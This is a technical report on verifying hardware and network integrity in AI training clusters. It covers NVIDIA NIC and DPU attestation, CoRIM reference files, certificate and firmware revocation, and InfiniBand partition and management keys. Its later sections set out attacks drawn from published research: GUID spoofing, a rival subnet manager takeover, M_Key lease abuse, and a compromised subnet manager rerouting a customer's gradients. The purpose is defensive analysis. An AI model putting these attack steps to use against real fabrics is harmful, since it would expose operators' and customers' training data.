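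An owner could turn on IMA in the DPU's Linux system to record the programs it runs. But the BlueField-3's measurement list has no entry for an IMA register, so the PSC's signature wouldn't protect the log. The owner would need another hardware-backed way to sign the log.

Some code closer to the network is also missing from the list. The BlueField-3 lets customers write their own congestion control, which decides how fast the card sends data. Since firmware 32.38.3056, the card can check customers' signatures on programs for its DPA, a programmable packet processor. This check can block an unapproved program, but it doesn't give a remote verifier a record of which program ran.

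Firmware 32.39.2048 added support for live firmware patches, which presumably change firmware without a restart. NVIDIA's release notes don't describe the patches' effect on measurements, so an operator who uses them should test whether the NIC firmware hash changes after a patch.

The PSC's report doesn't cover the DPU's own BMC, so the operator has to request a second report from the BMC's eRoT. According to NVIDIA, the release that added SPDM attestation to the BMC software also disabled kexec in the BMC's kernel. This removes one way an intruder could replace the running kernel after the eRoT has measured the stored image.

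### When the measurements became available

A product that supports SPDM doesn't necessarily return measurements. ConnectX-7 firmware 28.33.4030 introduced attestation, but NVIDIA (2023) warned that the CHALLENGE and GET_MEASUREMENTS commands did not work yet. The card returned its certificates but responded to both commands with a "not ready" message. An operator couldn't even confirm the card's identity this way, because anyone can copy a certificate and the card couldn't yet prove that it held the matching private key.

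Firmware 28.35.2000 allowed GET_MEASUREMENTS before CHALLENGE, so both commands were presumably working by then. NVIDIA's release history from May 2023 lists three releases in between but doesn't mention attestation for any of them. An operator running one of those releases would have to test whether the commands work or update the firmware.

The record for BlueField-3 is less consistent:

| Date | NVIDIA document | BlueField-3 support |
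|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Attestation document, edition 1.0 | Names BlueField-3 as a device with SPDM attestation |
| 2025, judging by the release number | BMC software 25.04 | Adds SPDM attestation for the BlueField NIC and the BMC's eRoT |
| December 2025 | Attestation document, edition 4.0 | Marks the measurements as support for a future release |
| March 2026 | Attestation document, edition 5.0 | Repeats that note |
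| Undated, after March 2026 | Attestation document, edition 6.0 | Gives the same measurements without the note |

NVIDIA's manual for BMC software 25.04 already described how to request signed measurements from the BlueField's PSC. Yet NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* (2025) and its next edition still described them as a future feature. NVIDIA doesn't explain the conflict, but the BMC may have gained the interface before the card's firmware could supply the values, much as early ConnectX-7 firmware accepted a request that it couldn't fulfil.

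The note's absence from edition 6.0 suggests that the measurements now work, but it doesn't show which firmware release first provided them. The release notes for seven BlueField-3 firmware releases, from 32.37.3012 to 32.42.1000, don't show this either, because they don't mention attestation or SPDM.

A buyer should therefore get that release number from NVIDIA in writing. The buyer can also test a card by sending a new nonce, checking the signature and comparing the PSC, NIC and Arm firmware hashes with NVIDIA's reference file for the installed release. A card that returns only a certificate chain would fail this test.

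### BlueField-4 and other manufacturers

NVIDIA's list of supported devices in edition 6.0 omits BlueField-4, the next DPU in the series. BlueField-4 may still support attestation, since NVIDIA may document it separately or later. Until then, a buyer can't assume that the BlueField-3 list applies to it, or that NVIDIA has closed the gap around the DPU's Linux system.

"Not found" and "open" in this table have the same meanings as in the switch comparison.

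| Device | Certificates | Signed measurements | Firmware or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA ConnectX-7 | Documented | Documented | Certificates from 28.33.4030, measurements by 28.35.2000 |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-8 | Documented | Documented | Attestation document of March 2025, firmware release open |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-9 | Documented | Documented | Attestation document of March 2026, firmware release open |
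| NVIDIA BlueField-3 | Documented | Documented | No "future release" note in edition 6.0, firmware release open |
| NVIDIA BlueField-4 | Not found | Not found | Edition 6.0 |
| AMD, Broadcom and Intel NICs and DPUs | Open | Open | Open |

AMD documents SPDM for some of its Alveo accelerator cards, a line it acquired with the chip company Xilinx. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* lists commands for the version, capabilities, algorithms and measurements, but none for certificates or challenges. A verifier would need another way to get a trustworthy public key for such a card. Alveo cards aren't NICs or DPUs, so this doesn't show what AMD's network cards can do.

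The Open Compute Project requirements that Palmer edited, with contributions from Broadcom and Intel engineers, list network cards among the devices that should attest. They also require a manufacturer to provide a statement describing how its device meets them. An operator considering a NIC or DPU from AMD, Broadcom or Intel can ask for that statement and the list of measurements, and ask which firmware release was the first to sign them.

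## Where do the expected measurements come from?

A correctly signed report from a NIC gives an operator the hash of the card's firmware. Hashes of malicious and genuine builds look equally random, so nobody can tell them apart by inspection. The operator needs a list of hashes for approved firmware and a reason to trust whoever wrote the list.

The hashes on that list are reference values. A verifier also needs endorsements, the manufacturer's signed statements about a device and its keys. Fedorkow and colleagues likewise distinguish proof that a device isn't counterfeit from proof that it has authorised software. Reference values are usually public, so anyone can write a program that returns the right hashes, and only a certificate chain shows that they came from a real card. The verifier still has to check the hashes, because a real card with a valid certificate can run altered firmware.

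An endorsement covers one device, normally for the device's whole life. A set of reference values covers every card of a model, but only for one firmware release. NVIDIA's standard block of 1,152 GPUs has 1,152 ConnectX-7 cards, so a verifier needs 1,152 endorsements but only one set of firmware hashes, provided all the cards are the same variant and run the same release.

NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes how the company organises endorsements for its NVLink switch trays. A root authority certifies an intermediate authority for TPM identities. The intermediate authority certifies an authority at each manufacturing facility, which certifies the individual devices. A verifier that trusts the root therefore trusts every facility below it.

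### CoRIM files and CoMID records

NVIDIA publishes its reference values in a format called CoRIM, which Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, define for both reference values and endorsements. A CoRIM file contains one or more CoMIDs (Concise Module Identifiers), and each CoMID describes one hardware or firmware module. For a BlueField-3, the layout is roughly this:

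```
CoRIM, with NVIDIA's signature
    CoMID for the SoC (the main chip)
        device identifiers
        expected hash of the PSC firmware
        expected hash of the Arm firmware
    CoMID for the NIC
        device identifiers
        expected hash of the NIC firmware
```

The file uses CBOR, a compact binary encoding, and its signature uses COSE, a companion standard. CoRIM also allows unsigned files, but a verifier can trust an unsigned file only as much as it trusts the file's source. The verifier can use a signed file from the operator or a public website, as long as it got NVIDIA's signing certificate from a source it trusts.

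The format allows parties other than the manufacturer to supply the expected measurements. Birkholz and colleagues name distributors and device owners as possible sources, which matters for operators who build their own software.

For the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA supplies three CoRIM files, one for each update package. The BMC package always includes an FPGA image, so its CoRIM has one CoMID for the BMC and one for the FPGA. If an owner updates the BMC but not the FPGA, the FPGA may not match the new CoRIM unless the old and new BMC packages contain the same FPGA firmware.

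The tray's components also keep two copies of their firmware, and NVIDIA's file gives the same expected value for both. If an owner updates only one copy, the tray fails the comparison even though both copies are genuine.

### An unfinished standard

CoRIM is still an Internet-Draft, the IETF's term for a work in progress. NVIDIA follows draft 06 and warns that its files may change once the IETF finishes the specification. Birkholz and colleagues published draft 06 in October 2024, and it expired in April 2025. Draft 11, from July 2026, is the latest.

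The working group began its last call for comments, usually the final step before it sends a document on for approval, on 27 October 2025. The document was still in last call at the March 2026 IETF meeting. The public history that Birkholz and colleagues maintain with the IETF shows that one early reviewer found only small faults and another found "issues". The group had requested a security review, but the history showed no result by early March 2026. In May, O'Donoghue (2026), an engineer at Qualcomm, was still discussing CoRIM signing on the group's mailing list.

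Michael Richardson formally assessed the draft for the IETF in August 2025 and judged it well designed but "quite complex/tedious". He noted that nearly all its implementers were also its authors, and thought another implementation would help. Until the standard is final, an operator should test any verifier on NVIDIA's files, because software written for draft 11 may not read draft 06 files correctly.

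### Where to get NVIDIA's files

Verifiers can download CoRIM files for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 from NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service. NVIDIA also publishes the ConnectX files with its official firmware releases.

The list includes no switches, so owners of GB200 switch trays or NVLink 6 switch chips would need to ask NVIDIA where to get their files.

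The amount of detail also varies by device. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, from an early edition of its attestation document, lists five entries for the ConnectX-7: a format version and the hashes of four successive levels of boot firmware. The newer ConnectX-8 also has reference values for settings, security versions and debug tokens.

### Comparing a BlueField-3 with its reference file

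NVIDIA wrote its comparison procedure for the GB200 switch tray, but the same steps should work for a BlueField-3. The procedure uses cocli, an open-source tool for CoRIM files.

1. Remove the first six bytes of the file. They contain a tag that identifies the format, and cocli can't process the file with the tag in place.
2. Extract the CoMIDs with cocli.
3. Convert each CoMID to JSON, a readable text format, and delete the first line of the output, which isn't part of the JSON.
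4. Select the CoMID for the component that produced the measurements.
5. Compare each measurement with the reference value for the same index, and ignore measurements that have no reference value.

These steps don't include a check of the CoRIM's signature. The verifier has to add one before it uses the contents, or an attacker could replace the file with one that lists malicious firmware as approved.

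Step 4 matters because even a healthy device will fail a comparison with the wrong CoMID. A BlueField-3 needs two CoMIDs for one report. The verifier can use the device identifiers in entry 11 to help find the right ones, because each CoMID's name also includes them.

The table shows a comparison for one card, using invented values and hashes shortened to four digits. NVIDIA's files store their values in base64, a text encoding, so a verifier may have to convert them before comparing them.

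| Entry | Subject | Card's value | Reference value | CoMID | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Format of the report | 1.0.0 | 1.0.0 | Both | Match |
| 2 | PSC firmware | a41c | a41c | SoC | Match |
| 3 | NIC firmware | 58e0 | 58e0 | NIC | Match |
| 4 | Arm firmware | 0d97 | 0d97 | SoC | Match |
| 5 | NIC rollback counters | b3f1 | None | None | Ignored |
| 6 | Arm rollback counters | 6c22 | None | None | Ignored |
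| 7 | NIC security configuration | e95a | None | None | Ignored |
| 8 | Arm security configuration | 17d4 | None | None | Ignored |
| 9 and 10 | Security configuration of the PSC's two layers of firmware | 82bb, 40fe | None | None | Ignored |
| 11 | Device identifiers | As expected | As expected | Both | Match |

The card passes. But suppose the operator saved all the values when it installed the card, and entry 8 was 3a60 then. In that case, the security configuration of the card's Arm side has changed since installation, and NVIDIA's procedure would not reveal it.

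The verifier should also check that every entry in the CoMID appears in the report. SPDM lets a requester ask for individual measurements, so an operator who wanted to hide altered Arm firmware from a customer could request only entries 2 and 3. Both would match, and a verifier that checked only the measurements in the report would not detect that entry 4 was missing.

### What the ignored entries leave unchecked

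NVIDIA excludes measurements that are specific to one device because it can't publish one correct value for them. If a verifier required a match on them, almost every healthy card would fail.

A legitimate change to hardware can make a device fail attestation. For example, NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel on some Hopper GPUs so that the customer can keep using the GPU. NVIDIA warned that this repair alters measurements that attestation checks, so with some driver versions a repaired GPU could fail attestation even though nobody had tampered with it.

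NVIDIA's early document describes the reference file as including only measurements that affect a device's security. The BlueField-3 file omits rollback counters and security configuration, though both plainly affect security. A card that passes may therefore still accept old firmware with a known flaw or have a protection switched off.

The owner could fill part of this gap by saving each card's values at installation. But the standard block of 1,152 GPUs has 576 BlueField-3 cards with six such entries each, so the owner would have to store 3,456 values and update them after every authorised change. If someone altered a card before it arrived, the owner would save the altered state as the correct one.

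Comparing cards with each other can help when a value doesn't depend on the individual card. The ConnectX-9's hash of its general hardware configuration has no reference value, but it should probably be the same on cards of the same variant. If one card out of a thousand differs, the operator has a reason to inspect it. Comparison doesn't work for the BlueField-3's six entries, which are specific to each card, and it won't detect a change that someone made to every card at the factory.

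### The missing value for the switch tray's bootloaders

NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) gives reference values for the switch tray's PCRs 0 and 7 but not for PCR 4, which records Shim, GRUB and the "kernel boot loaders". A verifier that follows NVIDIA's procedure therefore checks the UEFI firmware and the secure boot policy but not the hash of the software the firmware starts, so an old bootloader with a valid signature could pass.

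NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* gives references only for PCRs whose values stay the same across hardware and system configurations, so PCR 1, which records the configuration of the individual machine, has none. PCR 4 also has none, although trays with the same software release should start the same bootloaders. NVIDIA doesn't give a reason, but PCR 4 may also record failed attempts to start from another device, which would change its value.

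The table dates from December 2025. NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* lists two later editions of the attestation document, one from March 2026 and one undated. It is unclear whether either added a reference for PCR 4. An owner can check by extracting the TPM's CoMID for the installed release and looking for index 10, where NVIDIA lists PCR 4.

If index 10 is missing, the owner can install the official release on a spare tray, check the installation files' signatures, and save the PCR 4 value from a clean boot. This ties the value to NVIDIA's signed release, though the owner has to repeat the work for every update. An outside inspector would have to do the same or trust the owner's value.

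### When operators build their own switch software

An operator that compiles its own version of SONiC produces an image that nobody else has, so no vendor can publish its hash. The operator's own keys may also change the secure boot policy, and then a vendor's reference value for PCR 7 would no longer apply. The switch manufacturer could still supply a value for the UEFI firmware, unless the operator has changed that too.

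The verifier needs reference values from several sources. The switch builder can sign a CoRIM for the boot firmware, the chip company can sign one for the switch chip if the chip reports measurements, and the operator can sign one for SONiC. The verifier also needs rules about which signer may approve which values. Without them, it could accept a false value for the chip's firmware because the operator had signed it.

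This arrangement can work well for the operator's own security team. The build system calculates the hashes, a separate team signs the list of them, and the verifier rejects any switch running software that isn't on it. An intruder on a switch can't change the signed list, but an intruder in the build system is more dangerous because the system would then calculate and approve the hash of a malicious image.

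Attestation is harder for a customer or inspector to rely on, because the operator both wrote the software and vouches for it. A match between the measured and expected values shows only that the switch runs the software the operator chose.

Reproducible builds would let someone else check the operator's claim. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. An inspector could then:

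1. get the source code and build instructions from the operator
2. compile the image on its own computers
3. calculate the expected hashes
4. compare them with a fresh quote from the switch

If the build process inserts the current time or downloads the latest version of a library, two untampered builds of the same source code will have different hashes. SONiC images also usually include precompiled software from the switch chip's manufacturer. An inspector can check that everyone uses the same copy of that software, but can't rebuild it without the manufacturer's source code.

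A reproducible build connects a hash to source code, but showing that the code is safe requires reviewing it.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list of software releases. People can add entries to it but can't remove any without being detected. Before a supplier ships a release, it adds the release's hash to the log. Verifiers reject any hash that isn't in the log, even if the supplier signed it.

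Most such logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so a verifier doesn't have to download the whole list. To prove that a log with n entries includes a particular release, the operator sends about log₂ n hashes. For a log with a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The verifier combines them with the release's hash and checks that the result equals the top hash of the tree, which the operator has signed.

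A public log would help most against a targeted attack. A thief who stole a supplier's signing key could sign a special release for one customer, or a government could order the supplier to make one. The release and its reference values could both have valid signatures, and without a log, only the victim would ever receive them. The log would require the release to be public, so the supplier's engineers and other customers could ask what it was.

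A dishonest log operator could show different lists to different people, so independent organisations need to compare the signed top hashes they receive. Somebody also has to watch the log for unexpected entries. NVIDIA describes signatures on its CoRIM files but doesn't mention a public log.

An operator with a private SONiC build could publish the hashes of its images and keep the code secret. Customers would learn how many versions existed and when each one appeared, and the operator couldn't later deny having approved a particular image. Customers would still need someone with access to the code to tell them what each version did.

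### Cards modified by an equipment maker

Server manufacturers often sell NVIDIA cards with their own settings or firmware releases. NVIDIA marks the ConnectX-8's two hashes of the server manufacturer's settings as having reference values. It doesn't say whether its service has a file for every manufacturer's version, so a buyer should check this for the exact part number.

If only the equipment maker's hashes fail to match, the buyer can still use NVIDIA's values to check the firmware. The equipment maker should then vouch for the settings, ideally in its own signed CoRIM. If it has also changed the firmware, NVIDIA's hash won't match either, and the buyer needs the full set of expected measurements from the equipment maker.

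NVIDIA's identity certificate is similarly limited because it describes the device only as it left NVIDIA's production line. IETF's *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), an early draft, suggests platform certificates for devices that pass through resellers who modify them. The company that assembled the final product could use such a certificate to endorse what it had added.

### Withdrawing certificates

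A manufacturer may have to withdraw an endorsement, for example after someone extracts a device's private key or breaks into a factory's certificate authority. The certificate's signature is still mathematically valid, so the verifier has to check whether the manufacturer has revoked the certificate. Verifiers commonly do this with the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), sending the certificate's serial number and receiving a signed reply that gives its status.

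*NVIDIA Attestation* (2026) lists an OCSP service alongside NVIDIA's RIM service and a remote attestation service that appraises evidence for customers. These services support confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. A developer's forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, includes an OCSP check in the steps for a Hopper GPU. It isn't clear whether the OCSP service also covers certificates for NICs, DPUs and switch trays, so an operator should test it with a certificate from each type of device.

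The verifier also needs a rule for when it gets no answer. Management networks are often cut off from the internet, and an attacker could block the request on purpose. If the verifier treats a missing answer as approval, it will accept a revoked certificate, but if it treats one as failure, an outage at NVIDIA could stop the operator from admitting healthy cards. A reasonable compromise is to save recent signed answers and accept them for a limited time.

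Revoking a factory's authority affects far more devices than revoking one card's certificate. Every switch tray that the factory certified would fail attestation, including those that have not been compromised. Owners who have already issued their own certificates for the same keys, as OpenConfig recommends, could keep their switches in service while they investigated.

### Withdrawing old firmware

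Revoking certificates doesn't remove old firmware from use, because a card running it is still genuine. Reference values alone don't solve this either, because if a verifier keeps every CoRIM it has downloaded, a card running a vulnerable release will still match the file for that release.

The operator therefore has to decide which files still count. For devices that report a security version number, it can also set a minimum:

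`accept if the hash is on the approved list and security version ≥ minimum`

When NVIDIA fixes a serious firmware flaw, the operator adds the new CoRIM file, updates the cards and then removes the old file. Both firmware releases pass attestation until the old file is removed, so it makes sense to set a deadline for removing it. On the BlueField-3, which doesn't report readable security versions, removing the old file is the main protection against the flawed release.

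This rule is separate from the minimum that a card enforces on itself. The ConnectX-8 reports its own minimums for the PSC's bootloader, the PSC's main firmware and the NIC firmware. NVIDIA publishes no reference values for these, so the operator has to choose values and add them to the verifier's policy. If the card's own minimum stays too low, an intruder could reinstall a vulnerable release, and the card would run it until the verifier's next check.

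A card's first replaceable firmware signs the next layer's certificate, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that firmware could fake all the later measurements, including a high security version. The attacker couldn't change the L5 certificate, which contains the first firmware's hash. Once such a flaw is known, the verifier should reject every L5 certificate with a vulnerable firmware's hash, whatever the rest of the report contains.

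## How does an InfiniBand fabric control who may communicate and who may manage it?

An InfiniBand switch that passes attestation still forwards packets according to tables it gets from the subnet manager, software on another machine that discovers and configures the network, or fabric. The subnet manager decides which servers may communicate and which routes their packets take, so anyone who wants to know where the gradients go has to trust it as well as the switches.

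Ethernet clusters can keep their controls outside the network that customers' servers use. On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, for example, a server must authenticate itself to a system outside the training network before its switch port gives it access to that network. InfiniBand has no such admission step. Its subnet manager has to exchange packets with every network card over the fabric, so a customer's server is on the same network as the software that controls that network.

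### How the subnet manager configures the fabric

When an operator switches on a new fabric, the subnet manager configures it roughly like this:

1. It sends discovery packets from its own port. The switches have no forwarding tables yet, so each packet lists the ports it should leave through.
2. An agent on each NIC and switch replies with the device's type and its GUID, a 64-bit identifier stored in flash memory.
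3. The subnet manager gives each NIC port and switch a 16-bit local address.
4. It calculates the shortest paths and sends out the forwarding tables. As Schmitt, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerability Assessment of InfiniBand Networking*, explain, InfiniBand switches make no routing decisions of their own.
5. It tells each NIC, and usually the switch port next to it, which groups of servers the NIC belongs to.
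6. It repeats the discovery regularly to find restarted servers and failed links.

Subnet management packets do this work. They have their own queue on each device and their own virtual lane on each link, so heavy training traffic doesn't hold them up, but they use the same cables and switch chips as the gradients. Switches also connect to a separate management network, according to NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide, but that connection is for administrators.

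### Partitions and the P_Key

InfiniBand separates groups of servers with partitions, which resemble Ethernet's virtual LANs. Each data packet carries a 16-bit partition key (P_Key) in its header. The lower 15 bits identify the partition, which allows 32,768 values. The top bit is 1 for a full member of the partition and 0 for a limited member.

A packet's P_Key matches an entry in the receiver's table if both of these are true:

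`lower 15 bits of packet's key = lower 15 bits of receiver's key`

`at least one of the two top bits = 1`

An operator might give customer A partition 0x0123 and customer B partition 0x0456. Both customers' servers are full members, which sets the top bit of their keys, so A's servers have the key 0x8123 and B's have 0x8456. Every device also belongs to a default partition, whose key is 0xFFFF for full members and 0x7FFF for limited ones.

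| Sender | Sender's key | Receiver | Receiver's key | Same lower 15 bits? | Top bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first server | 0x8123 | A's second server | 0x8123 | Yes | 1 and 1 | Accept |
| A's first server | 0x8123 | B's server | 0x8456 | No | 1 and 1 | Drop |
| Subnet manager | 0xFFFF | A's first server | 0x7FFF | Yes | 1 and 0 | Accept |
| A's first server | 0x7FFF | B's server | 0x7FFF | Yes | 0 and 0 | Drop |

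The last row shows why limited membership exists. All servers need the default partition to reach the fabric's management services. If they were full members of it, A and B could use it to talk to each other, and their separate partitions would no longer keep them apart. Oracle therefore makes every customer server a limited member of the default partition and a full member of the customer's own partition. NVIDIA also recommends limited membership, but the operator has to configure it.

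### Where the NIC and the switch check the key

The sending NIC requires an application to choose its P_Key from the NIC's partition table, which only the subnet manager should be able to change. The receiving NIC compares the packet's key with its own table and drops the packet if nothing matches.

The switch next to a server can make the same comparison for packets coming from the server and packets going to it. The original design made this optional. In *Security Enhancement in InfiniBand Architecture*, Lee, Kim and Yousif simulated what happens without it. One of 16 nodes, connected by 2.5-gigabit links, flooded the network with packets for random destinations, whatever their partition. The receivers would drop packets with invalid keys, but only after those packets had used network capacity. The time that high-priority packets waited to enter the network rose by as much as 50 microseconds,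 from about 5.

Checking in both places also helps if one device is compromised. If someone alters a NIC's firmware to ignore its partition table, the neighbouring switch still drops the unauthorised packets. Oracle relies on both checks, and its NICs accept only signed firmware, even from a customer with root access (full administrative control of the server).

A compromised switch further along the path is harder to stop. It could change the P_Key in a packet and recalculate the checksum, and the key would then appear valid to the next switch and the receiving NIC.

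### M_Keys and the other management keys

Subnet management packets are exempt from P_Key checks, because the subnet manager has to reach devices before it has set up any partitions. Another number protects the devices' settings. The management key (M_Key) is a 64-bit value that the subnet manager stores on each device, and the device then rejects any change of settings that doesn't include it. How well this works depends on the protection level:

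| Level | Can someone without the key read settings? | What do they see if they ask for the M_Key? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | The real key |
| 1 | Yes | Zero |
| 2 or 3 | No | Nothing |

Level 0 prevents accidents but not attacks, since an attacker can ask for the key and then use it. NVIDIA recommends level 2.

The M_Key also has a lease period, which allows recovery if a subnet manager fails and nobody else knows the keys. When a device receives a wrong key, it alerts the subnet manager and starts a timer. If the subnet manager doesn't respond in time, the device stops requiring the key. An attacker who could crash the subnet manager might send one wrong key, wait, and take over the device. NVIDIA recommends a lease of 60 seconds. A sample configuration from Los Alamos National Security, which ran the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, uses a week. A lease of zero never expires,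 but the operator needs another way to recover from lost keys.

Other keys cover more specific tasks:

| Key | What it authorises |
|---|---|
| SM_Key | Taking over from another subnet manager |
| SA_Key | Sensitive requests to the subnet administrator, a directory service that runs beside the subnet manager |
| VS_Key | Requests from NVIDIA's diagnostic tools |
| CC_Key | Changes to congestion control |
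| N2N_Key | Messages between devices about routes and faults |
| AM_Key | Configuration of SHARP, NVIDIA's system for combining data inside switches |
| R_Key | Remote access to a region of a server's memory |

SHARP, like the NetReduce design, has switches do arithmetic on the data they carry, so someone with the AM_Key could interfere with how a training job's gradients are added up.

NVIDIA describes these keys as access tokens, so a device accepts the correct key from anyone who sends it. The keys don't encrypt or sign anything.

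### Attacks on InfiniBand management

Lee and colleagues objected that packets carry all these keys unencrypted. Someone who read an M_Key from a packet could reconfigure the device it belonged to. With a P_Key and an R_Key, they could read or write another server's memory. The paper proposed replacing one of each packet's checksums with a 32-bit authentication tag, calculated with a secret key that never appears in a packet. The chance of forging a tag would be about one in a billion.

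Reading the keys requires the right position on the network, though. Schmitt (2019), in *A Framework for Cyber Vulnerability Assessments of InfiniBand Networks*, could see memory keys in traffic only when capturing it from one of the two servers involved or from a place that received copies of their packets. Mireles, in *Implications and Limitations of Securing an InfiniBand Network*, likewise found that many common tools can't capture traffic between two other hosts. A compromised switch is therefore ideally placed to read the keys, unlike an ordinary customer's server.

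Guessing an M_Key is impractical. In a flooding test, Schmitt's two attacking hosts sent about 582,000 packets per second. At that rate, trying every possible 64-bit M_Key would take about a million years. Trying every 32-bit memory key would take two hours if the receiver kept accepting attempts, but a receiver that records errors should expose the attacker much sooner.

Los Alamos National Security warned that the permissions on one device file let any user on some machines send management packets. A user could then flood the network, switch off ports (including the subnet manager's own) or start a rival subnet manager. Its remedy was to turn on M_Keys.

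Schmitt carried out the takeover on a network of three PCs and one switch. One PC ran the real subnet manager and another ran a standby copy. Schmitt used a standard diagnostic tool to disable the switch port that led to the real subnet manager. After at least ten seconds, the standby copy took control, and Schmitt could turn the port back on.

Warren (2012), in *InfiniBand Primer and Basic Fabric Attacks*, impersonated another server by writing its GUID into a NIC's firmware with the manufacturer's tool. After a restart, the subnet manager read the victim's GUID from the attacker's NIC and gave that NIC the victim's old local address. This would let the attacker use any file system or database that was open only to the victim. The victim had to be offline, because the subnet manager logged a fatal error when it found both machines with the same GUID.

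*NeVerMore* (2022), which concerns data connections rather than management, showed that an ordinary user can inject packets into any RDMA connection on the same machine's NIC, even one the operating system's kernel created. The attack works partly because each packet identifies its destination connection but not its source connection. Giving each customer whole servers prevents this attack between customers, but not between programs on the same server.

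### Oracle's fabric for customers with root access

Oracle rents out GB200 servers on InfiniBand and gives customers root access to them, so its engineers had to assume that a customer would send malicious management packets. The account below is Oracle's own. The company says it validated the controls in its laboratory, but it gives no test results and mentions no outside tester.

When a customer creates a cluster, Oracle's control software picks a unique P_Key and gives the subnet manager the GUIDs of the customer's NICs. The subnet manager then programs the NICs and their neighbouring switches. When the customer gives up a server, the software removes that server's GUIDs from the partition.

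This made GUIDs the basis of customer separation, and Oracle then found that a customer with root access could change them. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, which is marketing material, calls GUIDs hard-coded and spoofing "nearly impossible", but NVIDIA's technical security guide warns that an untrusted NIC could report a false GUID and could even identify itself as a switch. Warren's demonstration and Oracle's experience both support the guide's warning.

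By default, the subnet manager isolates both devices when it finds a duplicate GUID, so an attacker could cut off a customer by copying the GUID of the customer's device. Oracle prevents this with a fixed topology file, which lists the GUID and port expected at each end of every link. Staff record the GUIDs at the factory while they test the racks. If a known GUID appears at the wrong switch port, the subnet manager disables that port and leaves the real owner's port enabled.

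Oracle gives every switch and NIC its own management key and changes the keys daily. Oracle says many InfiniBand operators use one key for the whole network. NVIDIA also recommends changing keys daily and allows changes as often as every ten minutes.

The NIC's firmware also blocks subnet management packets from the customer's operating system. This protects the fabric even while the subnet manager is down, when expired leases might leave devices open. An administrator can turn the block on or off with a single command, so a customer with root access could disable it if the setting weren't locked. Oracle locks it with a private key before handing over the server.

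Customers can still send other kinds of management packet, for example to ask the directory service for a route. Oracle limits how many of these packets the subnet manager's NIC accepts, both in total and from each server. It also requires a key for sensitive requests, such as those for GUIDs.

| Attack | Control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sends management packets | M_Keys and the firmware block | Anyone who obtains the keys and sends from a host without the block |
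| A rival subnet manager takes over | M_Keys, the SM_Key and a list of permitted GUIDs | The list alone is weak, because GUIDs can change |
| A server copies another's GUID | Topology file | Altered firmware on a NIC with the right GUID in the right place |
| A server floods the network with invalid P_Keys | Checks at the neighbouring switch | Floods with a valid P_Key |
| Someone reads keys from packets | A different key for each device, changed daily | A compromised switch on the path |

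Changing keys daily may not lock out an attacker who controls a switch, because the subnet manager sends new keys across the fabric and a switch on the route could presumably read them. NVIDIA's article mentions "encrypted key exchanges" in its conclusion, but NVIDIA's security guide doesn't explain what they are. An operator should ask NVIDIA whether they prevent a switch from reading the new keys.

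The topology file is also weaker evidence of a device's identity than a certificate. Checking against the file confirms that a device reports the expected GUID at the expected port, but a GUID isn't a secret and the device signs nothing. An operator could record each NIC's SPDM certificate next to its GUID and check both before adding the server to a partition.

### What a compromised subnet manager could do

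All these controls help a switch check whether a sender has the right key or identifier, but not what software is using it. If an intruder takes over the subnet manager's host, every device will accept the intruder's instructions as legitimate.

The intruder could steal the keys from the subnet manager's host instead of from the network. According to NVIDIA's *ibdiagnet InfiniBand Fabric Diagnostic Tool User Manual v2.9.0*, OpenSM, a widely used subnet manager, usually keeps files of device keys in a directory on its host. One of these files lists the M_Key for each GUID.

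Suppose the intruder also controls a server, X, and wants customer A's gradients. The attack might go like this:

1. The intruder adds X's GUID to A's partition. The subnet manager writes 0x8123 into the tables of X's NIC and the neighbouring switch.
2. X can now send packets to A's servers, and both P_Key checks accept them. X still can't reach A's memory without a valid connection and an R_Key.
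3. The intruder changes the forwarding tables so that A's traffic passes through a compromised switch. Schmitt also mentions altered forwarding tables as a way to copy traffic elsewhere.
4. The copied packets contain A's gradients and, if they are unencrypted, the R_Keys for A's memory. The intruder may be able to use those keys to write false gradients.

The intruder could also disable ports and stop the training run. Devices send their alerts about bad keys and changed links to the subnet manager, so the intruder could hide those alerts too.

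Oracle's extra controls would do little here, because the subnet manager itself enforces the topology file and changes the keys. The firmware block also has to be off on its host for the subnet manager to work. Signed firmware on the NICs still helps, since the intruder can't replace the firmware with an unsigned version.

Attesting the other devices wouldn't reveal the attack either. The switches' boot measurements would stay the same, and NVIDIA's lists of NIC measurements have no entry for partition tables.

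Oracle regularly compares its own records of customers and partitions with the subnet manager's. This should catch a mistake or a crude attack, but a compromised subnet manager could report the correct partitions and program different ones. A stronger check would read the partition tables from the switches over their separate management connection and compare them with the operator's records. This check would depend on the switches reporting their tables accurately, which is a good reason to attest them even though attestation doesn't cover the tables.

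### Can anyone attest the subnet manager's host?

NVIDIA sells a server, the UFM Enterprise Appliance, that runs its subnet manager. NVIDIA lists two ordinary Intel Xeon processors in the third-generation model. According to the user manual, an administrator turns on secure boot from the server's remote console by adding NVIDIA's certificate, confirming it at a ten-second prompt, and then changing a firmware setting. An operator who never does this could be running the fabric from a machine that doesn't check its own kernel.

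To confirm that secure boot is on, the manual says to run a command on the appliance, but a compromised operating system could fake the output. Secure boot is documented for this appliance, but no documentation was found of a TPM quote or other remote attestation. NVIDIA therefore documents better evidence for its InfiniBand switches than for the machine that controls them.

An operator could probably build the missing attestation for a subnet manager that runs on a server. If the server has a TPM, standard Linux tools can measure its boot, and IMA can record the subnet manager's program when it starts. The operator would have to compute the expected hashes, since NVIDIA's list of downloadable reference files covers only NICs and DPUs. Some fabrics run the subnet manager on a switch instead, where a boot quote would cover the kernel but not the subnet manager, which starts later.

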